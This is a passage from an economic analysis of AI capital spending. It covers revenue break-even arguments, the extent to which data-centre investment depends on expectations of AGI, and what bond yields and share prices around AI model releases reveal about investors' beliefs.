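A building boom doesn't guarantee gains later, either. Aldasoro and colleagues compared earlier investment booms, including the American technology boom of the 1990s, and found little evidence that growth was faster in the years after they ended.

### What does GDP miss?

GDP mostly counts what people pay for. Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a medical diagnosis adds nothing to GDP, apart from any advertising the chatbot shows. If that person would otherwise have paid for advice, GDP falls. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites studies that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access. Free AI services could well bring similar benefits. Such benefits matter for whether the spending is good for society, but they don't repay investors.

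Unmeasured reorganisation, which causes the J-curve in individual firms, could also be hiding gains in national productivity growth, but only while firms are doing more of it each year. Suppose firms spend 1% of their working hours redesigning how they work, having spent none the year before. Measured productivity growth is then about 1 point too low. If they spend 1% again the following year, measured growth is about right, though the measured level of productivity is still too low. When the work ends, measured growth is about 1 point too high. Reorganisation could therefore explain several more years of weak figures only if firms kept increasing the share of their time they spend on it.

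### How could one tell delay from absence?

People have misread early data before. Smith recalls that in 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted the internet would matter no more than the fax machine, although a productivity boom from information technology was already under way. Electricity took longer to raise productivity. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered ones, with every machine lined up along a single turning shaft. Productivity rose only in the 1910s, about thirty years after the invention, when small motors let factories put each machine where it was most useful.

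The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) finds AI's small effect on national productivity unsurprising, because adoption is still fairly low. That explanation is reasonable, but it would also fit a technology that never raises productivity. Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon have bet $400 on how fast American productivity will grow this decade, according to Marketplace, but the result won't show whether AI was responsible.

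Comparing firms over time would be more informative. Furman told Yicai that some firms have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI, most have hardly used it, and perhaps 10% have made large gains. If the gains are merely delayed, many of the firms that are struggling now should join the successful group within a few years. Industries that use AI heavily should also start to pull ahead of others after adopting it, in both TFP and output per hour. If firms that have used AI heavily since 2024 are still no more productive than similar firms by 2029, delay will be a poor explanation for the missing gains.

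The planned investment implies a more demanding test because it requires revenue of $2.4 trillion, about 7% of American GDP. If all of that had to come from domestic productivity gains by the end of 2030, output per hour would need to grow about 1.8 points a year faster than otherwise for four years. If half came from foreign sales, new products and customers won from rivals, the figure would be about 0.9 points. Such an acceleration is possible, since EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S* puts that of the mid to late 1990s at about 1.5 points. But it would be easy to see in the national figures, and it hasn't appeared yet.

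Investors can't wait as long as society can. A thirty-year delay like electricity's would outlast six generations of five-year chips.

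## How much of the spending rests on expectations of AGI?

No company's accounts separate capital spending in pursuit of AGI from other capital spending, and the same chips often serve both purposes. The available evidence is therefore indirect, such as what executives tell investors and who has agreed to pay for the capacity.

Much of the debate also leaves out the possibility that a data centre needs somewhat better models, but not AGI, to pay off.

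### Cahn's argument

David Cahn, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia, has made the best-known case that the spending depends on AGI. It began in *AI's $600B Question*, from June 2024, with a calculation of the yearly revenue needed to justify the spending. Cahn doubled Nvidia's expected yearly sales because chips were about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled the result so that whoever used the chips to serve customers could keep a 50% gross margin. This gave $600 billion, which implies Nvidia sales of about $150 billion. Even with generous guesses about what the big technology companies were earning from AI, revenue was about $500 billion short.

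The $600 billion is the revenue that the 2024 purchases must earn over their whole life, not each year, as Cahn (2026) explains in *AI's $1.5T Question*. Spread over five years, it is $120 billion a year, slightly less than the current run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Ordinary products could therefore roughly repay the 2024 purchases if they had nothing else to repay. But by July 2026 the same calculation gave $1.5 trillion for a single year's spending, and about $3 trillion for all spending since ChatGPT's release. Cahn's method also understates the revenue needed, because it leaves out the cost of capital. It requires $2 of revenue per dollar of capex, while the break-even formula requires about $2.64 over five years at a 10% cost of capital and a 50% cash margin.

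AGI entered the argument in October 2025, when Cahn wrote that "nothing short of AGI" could justify the investments that companies were proposing for the coming decade. Companies were then discussing 100 or even 250 gigawatts of new data centres. At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of about $41 billion per gigawatt, these would cost $4.1 trillion to $10.3 trillion. If they all ran at once, they would need roughly $2.2 trillion to $5.4 trillion of revenue a year. Cahn's claim did not cover the data centres that companies had already built.

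Cahn also made an exception for Microsoft and Amazon, which he thought were increasingly building for customers adopting existing AI. He thought only AGI could explain the strategy of Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Microsoft and Amazon plan to spend about $390 billion in 2026, more than half the total for the four biggest spenders, so the exception is large. It was probably too generous, though, because both companies rent a great deal of computing to labs that assume in their own plans that models will get much better.

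### Did AI progress slow down?

In 2025, Cahn was puzzled that spending was rising while AGI seemed to be getting further away. He wrote that new models were improving less despite much larger training clusters, and that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was predicting a decade of agents instead of AGI in 2027. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* described a new consensus that AGI would arrive in the 2030s at the earliest, and warned that today's data centres could be outdated by then.

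The premise that progress was slowing has not held up. Cahn (2026), in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, describes AI capabilities as "jumping upwards". His examples from the past six months include designing chips and circuit boards and doing PhD-level battery research. In 2025 he cited annual revenue run rates of $12 billion for ChatGPT and $5 billion for Anthropic. The figures are now about $50 billion for OpenAI and $80 billion for Anthropic. Evans attributed Anthropic's growth primarily to coding agents that work.

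It is less clear whether experts had become more pessimistic about AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates. But their main survey comparison covers only 2022 and 2023, so it doesn't show what experts thought in 2025. The markets and computing models centre on the 2030s, which fits Cahn's account fairly well. A date in the 2030s was later than some people's earlier forecast of 2027, but much sooner than most forecasters had expected a few years before.

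Sarma and colleagues also treat heavy investment as a sign that AGI may be near, because it reflects informed bets by people with money at stake. It would be circular to use that conclusion to justify the investment, because the conclusion is itself based on the investment.

Cahn now says that coding gives AI companies a clearer way to earn back their investment, but he still considers the level of capital spending unsustainable. On Big Technology Podcast, he discussed how the pursuit of AGI was driving companies to keep spending. His case now rests mainly on how much revenue the companies need. Faster progress makes that amount easier to reach but doesn't reduce it.

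### What do the companies say the money is for?

The labs are the most open about pursuing AGI. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, Storm quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "I don't care if we burn $50 billion a year, we're building AGI." Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as basing the company's core plan on AI that builds better AI.

SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, makes the largest claims. In its prospectus, it estimates its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion, which *Portents Of Doom* (2026) compares with an American GDP of nearly $32 trillion. An addressable market is what a seller could earn by winning every possible customer, not a sales forecast. AI applications in business make up $22.7 trillion of the total. Wachter and Wachter traced that number to an estimate of the entire digital economy in 2026, and today's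 AI could replace only a small part of that. SpaceX also aims to launch 100 gigawatts of AI computing into orbit a year, starting as early as 2028.

The older companies talk more about customers. Amazon attributed its 2026 budget to "strong demand for our existing offerings" and to opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and satellites. Meta cites its superintelligence lab as well as its existing business, but when it raised its 2026 guidance by $10 billion in April, it mainly cited higher component prices. Some of the growth in capex therefore reflects higher prices rather than greater ambitions.

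Milmo, in *‘We could hit a wall’*, quotes the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who argues that people can expect generative AI to transform advertising, search, software and social networks without believing in AGI. Evans compared AI spending with the roughly $600 billion a year spent on oil and gas extraction. The four largest AI spenders now exceed that amount. The comparison shows that the world can afford such sums, but oil companies sell a product with a proven market of that size.

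Executives' statements are weak evidence of how much the spending rests on expectations of AGI. Labs that need investors' money have a reason to talk about AGI, while listed companies with negative free cash flow have a reason to talk about customers. Most of these executives could still sincerely believe in both AGI and customer demand.

### Which plans already have customers?

Contracts are better evidence than speeches. Wachter and Wachter collected figures from company filings for revenue that customers had agreed to pay but cloud companies had not yet earned.

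| Company, early 2026 | Contracted future revenue |
|---|---|
| Microsoft (commercial customers) | $627 billion |
| Oracle | $553 billion |
| Google Cloud | $460 billion |

These sums are weaker evidence of demand for existing AI than they seem, because much of the money may be owed by OpenAI. It has committed to buying $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, and Milmo reports a $300 billion deal with Oracle. If the totals include nearly all of both deals, OpenAI accounts for almost half of the two companies' contracted revenue. The deals add up to $550 billion, 11 times OpenAI's current yearly revenue, so OpenAI can pay only if its sales grow enormously or investors keep supplying the money.

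A signed contract can move the bet on future AI from the cloud company to its customer without removing it. Oracle has reduced its risk in some of its largest AI contracts by having customers pay for the chips in advance or supply their own. Even so, it has told investors to expect its cloud infrastructure revenue to grow from $18 billion to $144 billion in four years.

Contracts with the labs also support many of the plans for 2027. OpenAI is due to start using about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips that year, and Anthropic has secured up to 5 gigawatts of them over a longer period. Alphabet has agreed to supply several gigawatts of its chips to customers' own sites and expects most of the revenue in 2027.

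Demand goes well beyond the labs, though. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong cloud growth at both companies. According to Fitzgerald, in January the four largest spenders planned at least $640 billion of capex for 2026, and by July they had raised that to between $720 billion and $745 billion. The increase fits a response to customers better than a fixed plan to reach AGI, which would have given the companies less reason to change their spending within six months. However, higher component prices explain part of the increase.

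Chips are scarce as well. 董's *顶尖风投a16z* reports a discussion in which partners and an adviser at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that almost every AI chip now has a buyer before it is made, and that suppliers have already sold key components through 2028. They contrasted this with the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s, many of which lay unused. The firm had just launched a fund to invest in AI infrastructure. But advance chip sales reflect demand from cloud companies and labs, which may exceed what their customers will pay for.

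Shortages can also end quickly. In June 2024 Sequoia Capital reported that the chip shortage of late 2023 had almost entirely disappeared. The current shortage is good evidence that customers will use the capacity opening in the next year or so, but it is a poor guide to demand in 2029.

The companies' own obligations extend much further into the future. In the nine months to March 2026, Microsoft's commitments for leases that had not yet begun, mainly on data centres, rose from $92.7 billion to $196.6 billion. Some of those leases won't start until financial year 2031. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose from $332 billion in March to $924 billion by September. A company that signs such contracts is relying on future demand, and probably on AI that hasn't been developed yet.

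### Spending to keep up with rivals

Fear of losing its existing business can also lead a company to spend heavily, even if it doesn't believe in AGI. In Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, David Cahn considers a company that knows AI will matter as much as the internet and has no competitors. He thinks it would build slowly, waiting for some revenue, seeing how new cooling systems performed and changing its designs as models changed. A company with competitors can't wait, because a rival may buy the land and power first.

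Suppose two cloud companies each earn $50 billion a year from existing customers, who prefer the supplier with more computing capacity. The table shows one company's yearly profit after the cost of any new data centres.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | $50 billion | $30 billion |
| Company builds | $60 billion | $40 billion |

The company earns $10 billion more by building, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both build, and each ends up with $40 billion instead of the $50 billion it would have had if neither had built. This can happen even if AI gains no new abilities. The revenue each company avoids losing is incremental to that company and can justify its investment, even though building adds costs and no revenue for the two combined.

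Investors describe the real market in similar terms. Briefly's *Big Tech's huge AI spend* quotes Tony Yoseloff, the investment chief of the hedge fund Davidson Kempner: "You have to invest in it because your peers are investing in it." R&D World (2026) adds that a company that spends too little risks losing skilled staff as well as customers.

Defending existing business probably can't, by itself, explain spending at today's scale. Cahn valued the cloud market at $250 billion a year. By the break-even formula, the four companies' 2024 capex required about $130 billion of revenue a year, which fear of losing half that market could just about justify. Their 2026 capex requires about $390 billion a year, more than the whole market was worth when Cahn wrote. The market has grown since, and Alphabet is also protecting its search business, but the companies must expect a good deal of new revenue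 too.

One company's belief in AGI can also lead its rivals to spend more. If Meta buys more chips because it expects superintelligence, Alphabet may match it for fear of losing engineers and advertisers. Alphabet's extra spending then depends on Meta's expectation, even if Alphabet doesn't share it. If one or two companies stopped believing in AGI, several others might cut their spending too.

### How large a gain would justify the spending?

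Wachter and Wachter ask what the companies would have to believe for their investment to make sense. They assume that companies keep adding equipment until the last dollar spent only just earns back its cost. In their model, if a technology makes the AI sector twice as productive, companies profit from owning twice as much capital, so the amount they invest reveals how large a productivity jump they think has happened.

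They put the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $2,452 billion for 2024 to 2027, using forecasts for the last two years. In 2022 it was $155 billion. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year and the companies were only replacing it, they must have owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of it. Suppose productivity then multiplies by *g*. In the four years from 2024, the companies have to

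- replace the wear on the old equipment in the first year, which costs 0.25 × 620;
- expand the stock from 620 to 620*g*, which costs (*g* − 1) × 620;
- replace the wear on the larger stock in each of the next three years, which costs 3 × 0.25 × 620*g*.

The total is 620 × (1.75*g* − 0.75). Setting this equal to 2,452 gives

*g* = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7.

The investment breaks even if AI has made the sector about 2.7 times as productive. The sector was about 3.1% of the economy beforehand, so the extra output is roughly 1.7 × 3.1%, or about 5% of GDP, by 2030. Wachter and Wachter call this their moderate scenario, and it needs no further breakthrough. Without the 2027 forecast, the factor falls to about 2.0 and the extra output to 3% of GDP, so the investment planned for that year accounts for about two-fifths of the required gain.

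Their other scenarios add one or two further jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Addition to GDP by 2030 | Yearly investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | One | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | Two | 58% | $3,192 billion |

They give each jump a 50% chance, which represents maximum uncertainty and isn't an estimate from data.

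Without another jump, it makes sense for the companies to invest only about $441 billion a year once the boom is over (last column), about 40% of the $1,090 billion forecast for 2027. Analysts expect spending of $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Continuing to spend that much into the 2030s would make sense only if there were another jump, though it might fall well short of AGI.

The model also suggests that the companies don't fully believe the boldest predictions about AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could arrive around 2028. Wachter and Wachter calculate that 300 million extra office workers of average skill would add $52 trillion a year to output, far more than even their singularity scenario assumes. Companies confident of that gain would want to invest more than $3 trillion a year. The actual companies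 plan to invest about a third of that in 2027, either because they have doubts or because they can't get enough chips and power.

### How far can the model be trusted?

In the model, spending up to 2027 makes sense without AGI, but only if the 5% jump in productivity actually occurs. That gain is about eight times Acemoglu's estimate for a whole decade. It is closer to the most optimistic task-based estimates, such as Aghion and Bunel's 6.8%, but has to arrive sooner. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom is "in investment data, but not yet in productivity data".

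The result also can't show that the companies are right, because the gain is inferred from their spending. If managers have misjudged the technology, as the builders of fibre-optic networks did in the late 1990s, the same equation gives the size of their mistake.

A race creates a similar problem, because each company may be building for a share of the market that they can't all win. For example, if each expects its share to grow by half, it would want 1.5 times as much equipment for that reason alone. Productivity would then have to rise by a factor of only 2.7/1.5 = 1.8 to explain the rest. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The factors are 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. So the investment is large at every company, but a company hoping to take its rivals'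 customers would also buy more equipment than its productivity justified.

The separate results support Cahn's view of Oracle but not his contrast between Microsoft and Meta, because Microsoft needs a larger jump than Meta. Amazon's factor is probably too low, because its 2022 capex included a lot of warehouse spending.

The assumption that all 2022 capex was for AI also affects the main result. Suppose only half was for AI, and the other half, spent on things such as warehouses and offices, continued at the same level. The starting stock then falls to $310 billion, AI investment from 2024 to 2027 falls to $2,142 billion, and the factor rises from 2.7 to 4.4. But the larger factor applies to a sector half the size, so the gain in GDP is still about 5%. Lowering the depreciation rate to 15% reduces the factor to 2.2, and the gain is again nearly 5%. The factor is therefore sensitive to these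 two assumptions, but the gain in GDP hardly changes.

### Who depends most on future AI?

The evidence suggests that the answer differs by company. The table gives estimates of how much each group of companies depends on AI becoming clearly better than it is today, though not necessarily reaching AGI.

| Spender | Capacity in use or due by the end of 2027 | Later plans |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet | Low to moderate: they have many customers, but the labs are among the largest | Moderate to high: the labs must grow into their contracts |
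| Meta | Moderate: advertising could repay a year or two of overbuilding | High, but Meta can still delay buying servers |
| Oracle and CoreWeave | Moderate to high: they rely on a few very large customers | High |
| Anthropic | Moderate: sales cover most costs, but most of its computing goes into future models | High |
| OpenAI | High: investors cover about half of its costs | Very high |
| SpaceX | High: its AI plans far exceed any present market | Very high |

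The three companies in the first row plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026, around four-fifths of the total for the four biggest spenders. Most of this year's spending therefore comes from companies with large existing businesses and many paying customers. Some of them could absorb a bad investment more easily than others. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cash flow was well above expectations in October, while rising costs were pushing some of its rivals to raise more money from investors.

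## What do stock and bond prices say about those expectations?

Wachter and Wachter inferred what AI companies expect from how much they invest. Bond and share prices give a separate clue because they also reflect the views of people who don't sell AI. Government bonds are especially useful because they pay the same fixed sums whether or not any AI company succeeds.

### Why would AGI raise interest rates?

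People save mainly to have money when they need it more. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a few years has little reason to save now, and may prefer to borrow. Someone who expects AI to have killed everyone by then has no reason to save. If enough people hold either belief, lenders become scarce and borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) applied this standard economic argument to AI in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

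In the simplest model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) follows the Ramsey relation:

r = ρ + θg

Here *g* is the yearly growth in people's consumption, and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. ρ is the return they would want even with no growth, which partly reflects the chance that they won't be alive to spend the money.

Chow and colleagues give an example with ρ = 1% and θ = 1. The real rate is 2% if consumption grows by 1% a year, and 31% if AI raises that growth to 30%. If growth stays at 1% but people see a 5% chance of extinction each year, ρ rises to about 6% and the real rate to about 7%.

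Actual rates are far below 31%. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives a real yield of 2.91% on ten-year American government bonds at the start of December. (A bond's yield is the yearly return from buying it today and holding it until it pays out.) If the Ramsey relation is roughly right, investors therefore can't be confident of explosive growth within ten years.

Investors could still think AGI is possible. Suppose they see a 10% chance that consumption will grow by 30% a year for the next ten years, and a 90% chance that it will grow by 1%. Valuing a ten-year bond separately in each outcome gives a real rate of about 3.0%, only one point higher than if AGI were impossible. This is lower than the 4.9% implied by average growth of 3.9%, because savers care most about the outcomes in which they stay poor, and there is a 90% chance that they will still need the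 money.

That is close to the actual yield, but the yield has other explanations. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that in May, when 30-year yields reached their highest level since 2007, analysts blamed AI companies' borrowing, fears of inflation and changing expectations about the Federal Reserve. The Dallas Fed (2026) estimated that AI companies' bonds could add about an eighth as much long-term debt to the market this year as the government's bonds. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, adds that investors no longer pay as much extra for the safety of American government bonds, which raises their yields.

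In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still historically normal. He thought the rate ruled out investors confidently expecting 30% growth in the near future, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5%.

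Some evidence supports the theory. Using surveys of forecasters in 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. But none of the forecasts came close to 30% growth. Expected growth could also fail to raise rates if AI produced new goods so attractive that rich people still badly wanted more money, or if people cared only about how their income compared with everyone else's.

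### What happens to bonds when a lab releases a new model?

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond yields changed around the release of new AI models, which avoids having to interpret the level of interest rates. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

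Long-term yields fell around these releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. For some bonds, the average fall was more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points). Bond prices rise when yields fall. A bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $67.56 at a 4% yield and $68.21 at 3.9%.

Yields move all the time, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the falls. In their main test, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same year, 5,000 times, and checked how often the random dates produced changes at least as large. They also split the releases into two groups using Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. The forecast date for AGI moved closer around the time of 17 releases, which suggests faster progress than expected, and further away around the time of the other 13.

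The table's p-values for government bonds show how likely yield changes this large would be if AI releases had no connection with yields. They account for the number of bonds tested.

| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Forecast date moved closer (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast date moved away (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 |

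The evidence is fairly strong for releases that brought good news about progress, but there is none for other releases. Because labs might time their releases in response to each other, a second test kept the release dates fixed and shifted the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The results were weaker, but the fall in yields around good news was still statistically significant over the shorter period (p = 0.030).

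Yields also fell more around releases that brought the forecast date forward by more. For ten-year inflation-protected bonds, the correlation was 0.61 over the shorter period and 0.22 over the longer one, though the 0.22 could be chance.

Oddly, yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news may not have been very bad. Even around the 13 disappointing releases, the forecast chance of human-level AI by 2040 rose by half a percentage point on average, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

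An earlier version, Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), also found falling yields, using releases from 2023 and 2024. It concluded that investors had lowered their expectations of growth, or of extreme outcomes such as extinction, and that the releases might have made them more pessimistic. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No". The 2026 version makes that answer hard to defend, because it found that yields fell mainly when AI was progressing faster than expected. It concludes that investors take large economic effects from AI seriously, but it doesn't settle what kind of effects they expect.

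### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

Taken literally, the Ramsey relation implies that the average release made investors more pessimistic about growth. Long-term rates fell by about 0.098 points per release. With θ = 2, that means expected annual growth fell by 0.049 points per release, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points per release. Andrews and Farboodi find these changes surprisingly large and look at other explanations.

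Extreme outcomes can't fully explain the changes in bond prices. Human extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, and so would limitless wealth, because nobody would need the money. A change in the chance of either should therefore leave the ratio of the two bonds' prices unchanged. The ratio instead rose for longer-term bonds, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the fall in yields.

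**Greater uncertainty.** Releases may have made investors less sure about future growth, so that they saved more in case things went badly. Adding uncertainty to the Ramsey relation gives

r = ρ + θg − ½θ²V

where *V* is the variance of growth. With θ = 2, raising the standard deviation of growth from 2% to 3% increases the last term from 0.08% to 0.18%, which lowers the real rate by 10 basis points. That is about the right size. But in Andrews and Farboodi's model, uncertainty about long-run growth builds up over time, so it should lower rates more for distant years than for nearer ones. They found that rates beyond ten years fell by about the same amount at every horizon, so uncertainty seems to explain little.

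AI could make shareholders richer while threatening the wages of people who own no shares. Those workers might save more in safe bonds, which would lower yields even if the economy grew faster. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If this is right, low interest rates are poor evidence against AGI, and the argument by Chow and colleagues is much weaker.

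*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, argues that faster growth makes government debt safer because tax revenue rises with the economy, while most public spending rises much less. By official rules of thumb, if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for ten years, the American government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. The post estimates that 0.1 percentage points of extra growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, and lower yields by about 70 basis points.

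On those figures, only about 0.013 points of extra growth per release, or 0.2 points over all 17, would explain the 9-point fall that the post reports around each release. This is far more believable than investors lowering their growth expectations by 1.5 points while AI was improving. But Andrews and Farboodi point out that the price of insurance against a default by the American government hardly moved around the releases. A government can also reduce the real value of its debts through inflation, but that wouldn't explain why yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too.

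*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) studied 47 model releases, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. Yields fell by about 10 basis points around closed releases and rose by about 10 around open ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out. Investors may expect profits from closed models to go to a few companies, whose wealthy owners save much of the money, and open models to spread the gains more widely. Open models might also lead more companies to borrow for their own AI systems.

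The two studies disagree. Björkegren found no clear difference in how yields moved around releases that brought forecasts of AGI forward and those that pushed them back. Andrews and Farboodi still found that yields fell mainly around good news when they added releases from Meta and DeepSeek, which were mostly open, though the evidence was weaker. It may take several more years of data to tell who is right, because there have been so few releases and many were only days apart. If Björkegren is right, AI releases haven't pushed yields down overall, and there is no large loss of expected growth to explain.

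### What can share prices add?

*Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2025) cites an estimate attributed to Goldman Sachs that AI-related companies had gained roughly $19 trillion in market value since ChatGPT's release. Investors can pay more for a share for very different reasons, so share prices may be a less direct guide to their expectations than they seem.

A simple formula for the price of a share is

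P = D / (k − h)

where *D* is next year's payment to shareholders, *k* is the yearly return they require, and *h* is the yearly growth in payments. If a company will pay $2 a share next year, investors require 9% and payments grow by 4% a year, the share is worth 2 / (0.09 − 0.04) = $40. Suppose the price then doubles to $80. Any of these beliefs would explain it.

| What investors now believe | Calculation | Price |
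|---|---|---|
| Payments will grow by 6.5% a year | 2 / (0.09 − 0.065) | $80 |
| There is a 5% chance that AGI makes the share worth $840, and otherwise nothing changes | 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 840 | $80 |
| A return of 6.5% is enough | 2 / (0.065 − 0.04) | $80 |

Only the second belief involves AGI. (No company can outgrow the economy forever, although the first row might imply otherwise. But a decade of much faster growth could have the same effect.) A single price can't determine three unknowns, and many combinations of smaller changes would also give $80.

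Expecting AGI could even lower share prices. Suppose AI raises growth in both consumption and payments to shareholders by 1 percentage point a year. If θ is 1, the required return also rises by 1 point under the Ramsey relation, and the share is still worth $40. If θ is 2, the required return rises by 2 points and the price falls to 2 / (0.11 − 0.05), or about $33. A greater risk of extinction would lower the price further.

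High share prices for AI companies don't require fast economic growth either. Andrews and Farboodi note that these companies could become very profitable by replacing workers at slightly lower cost, which might barely change economic growth. They also found that neither Nvidia's share price nor the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, responded clearly to the 30 releases. Opposing effects may have cancelled out, or investors may have anticipated the news.

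Other evidence can help separate the explanations. If investors expect fast ordinary growth, profits should rise quickly within a few years. If investors in general are accepting lower returns, shares with no connection to AI should be expensive too. A small chance of an enormous payoff is the hardest to test, because the payoff will probably never come even if investors have judged the odds correctly.

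### Could optimism make itself true?

In Caballero's model, future profits depend partly on today's share prices, because high prices lead companies to build. Arguments about an AI bubble usually treat share prices only as good or bad predictions of those profits.

The model relies on two effects of AI. First, AI equipment can do some of the workers' tasks itself, so companies can add a lot of it before returns fall. Returns on ordinary machines normally fall with each one added, because there are only so many workers to use them. Second, AI equipment shifts income from workers to its owners. As the owners get richer, they save a larger share of their income, and competition between savers lowers their returns.

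Suppose AI equipment earns 8% a year, whether there is a little or a lot of it. If its owners are only moderately rich, they require 10%, so nobody builds more. If they are much richer, they accept 6%, and building pays. The economy could therefore settle with either a little AI equipment or a lot, using the same technology. Optimism can move it from one to the other:

1. Investors come to expect the outcome with a lot of AI equipment.
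2. Share prices jump. A data centre that costs $100 million to build might now have a market value of $130 million.
3. Companies build more, because each new data centre is worth $30 million more than it costs.
4. AI takes over more of the workers' tasks, and income shifts to the owners.
5. The owners save more, and interest rates eventually fall.
6. The market value of a data centre returns to roughly what it costs to build, but the economy now has far more of them, and lower interest rates make their returns sufficient.

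This works only if building is neither too easy nor too hard. If companies could build instantly, new supply would keep market values close to building costs. If building were too slow, high share prices wouldn't lead companies to build enough equipment to reach the new outcome.

The boom can also collapse partway through. Suppose a disappointing model or a financial shock makes investors lose confidence, and the market value of the data centre falls to $80 million. Companies stop building, and their existing equipment wears out. The owners never become rich enough to accept lower returns, so further investment is no longer worthwhile. Investors' pessimism has then fulfilled itself, even though AI works as well as before.

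In the model, interest rates stay fairly high early in the boom and fall sharply only later, which is compatible with today's high real yields. The model is also compatible with yields falling after good news, if investors expect AI to make the owners of capital richer and lead them to save more. Because it fits both high and falling yields, the model is hard to test using bond prices.

### Is "bubble or fundamentals" the right choice?

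In Caballero's model, the answer depends on how productive AI is and how much the investment costs to finance:

- If AI is productive enough, the economy ends up with a lot of AI equipment whatever investors believe at first. High valuations then rest on fundamentals in the ordinary sense.
- If AI disappoints, the outcome with a lot of equipment doesn't exist. Large government deficits, higher borrowing costs or equipment that becomes obsolete too quickly can also rule it out. The boom then can't justify its valuations, and "bubble" is a fair description.
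- Between these extremes, both outcomes are possible. High valuations can prove correct, but only if investors remain confident for long enough.

In the middle case, we couldn't conclude from a crash that the original prices were irrational, or from a successful boom that success was inevitable. Analysts also can't value the companies by forecasting profits independently of share prices, because those profits depend on investors continuing to support the construction.

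This middle case doesn't require AGI. AI only has to do enough of people's work to shift a large amount of income to the owners of capital, and the model limits how much labour AI can replace. But that shift would still be much larger than the changes researchers have measured so far, and selling useful assistants wouldn't necessarily cause it.

Caballero presents the model as a possibility, not as evidence that the current boom works this way, and doesn't claim that today's valuations are fully rational. The model leaves out risk, so its investors don't demand extra return for the chance of a crash. Real investors probably would, which would make the boom more expensive to finance and the outcome with a lot of AI equipment harder to reach. Nvidia's yearly release of better chips has a similar effect if it makes existing equipment obsolete sooner.

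## Would the investment pay if AI stopped improving now?

Share prices and spending plans reflect both what AI earns today and what investors hope it will earn later. The stopped-progress case separates the two by holding AI's abilities at their December 2026 level while more people and firms adopt AI. Engineers can still make the models cheaper to run, and firms can still get better at using them, but no new model can do work that today's best can't. The case is hypothetical, since AI is improving quickly and shows no sign of stopping.

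### What can AI do in late 2026?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Freelancers had already done most of them. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it.

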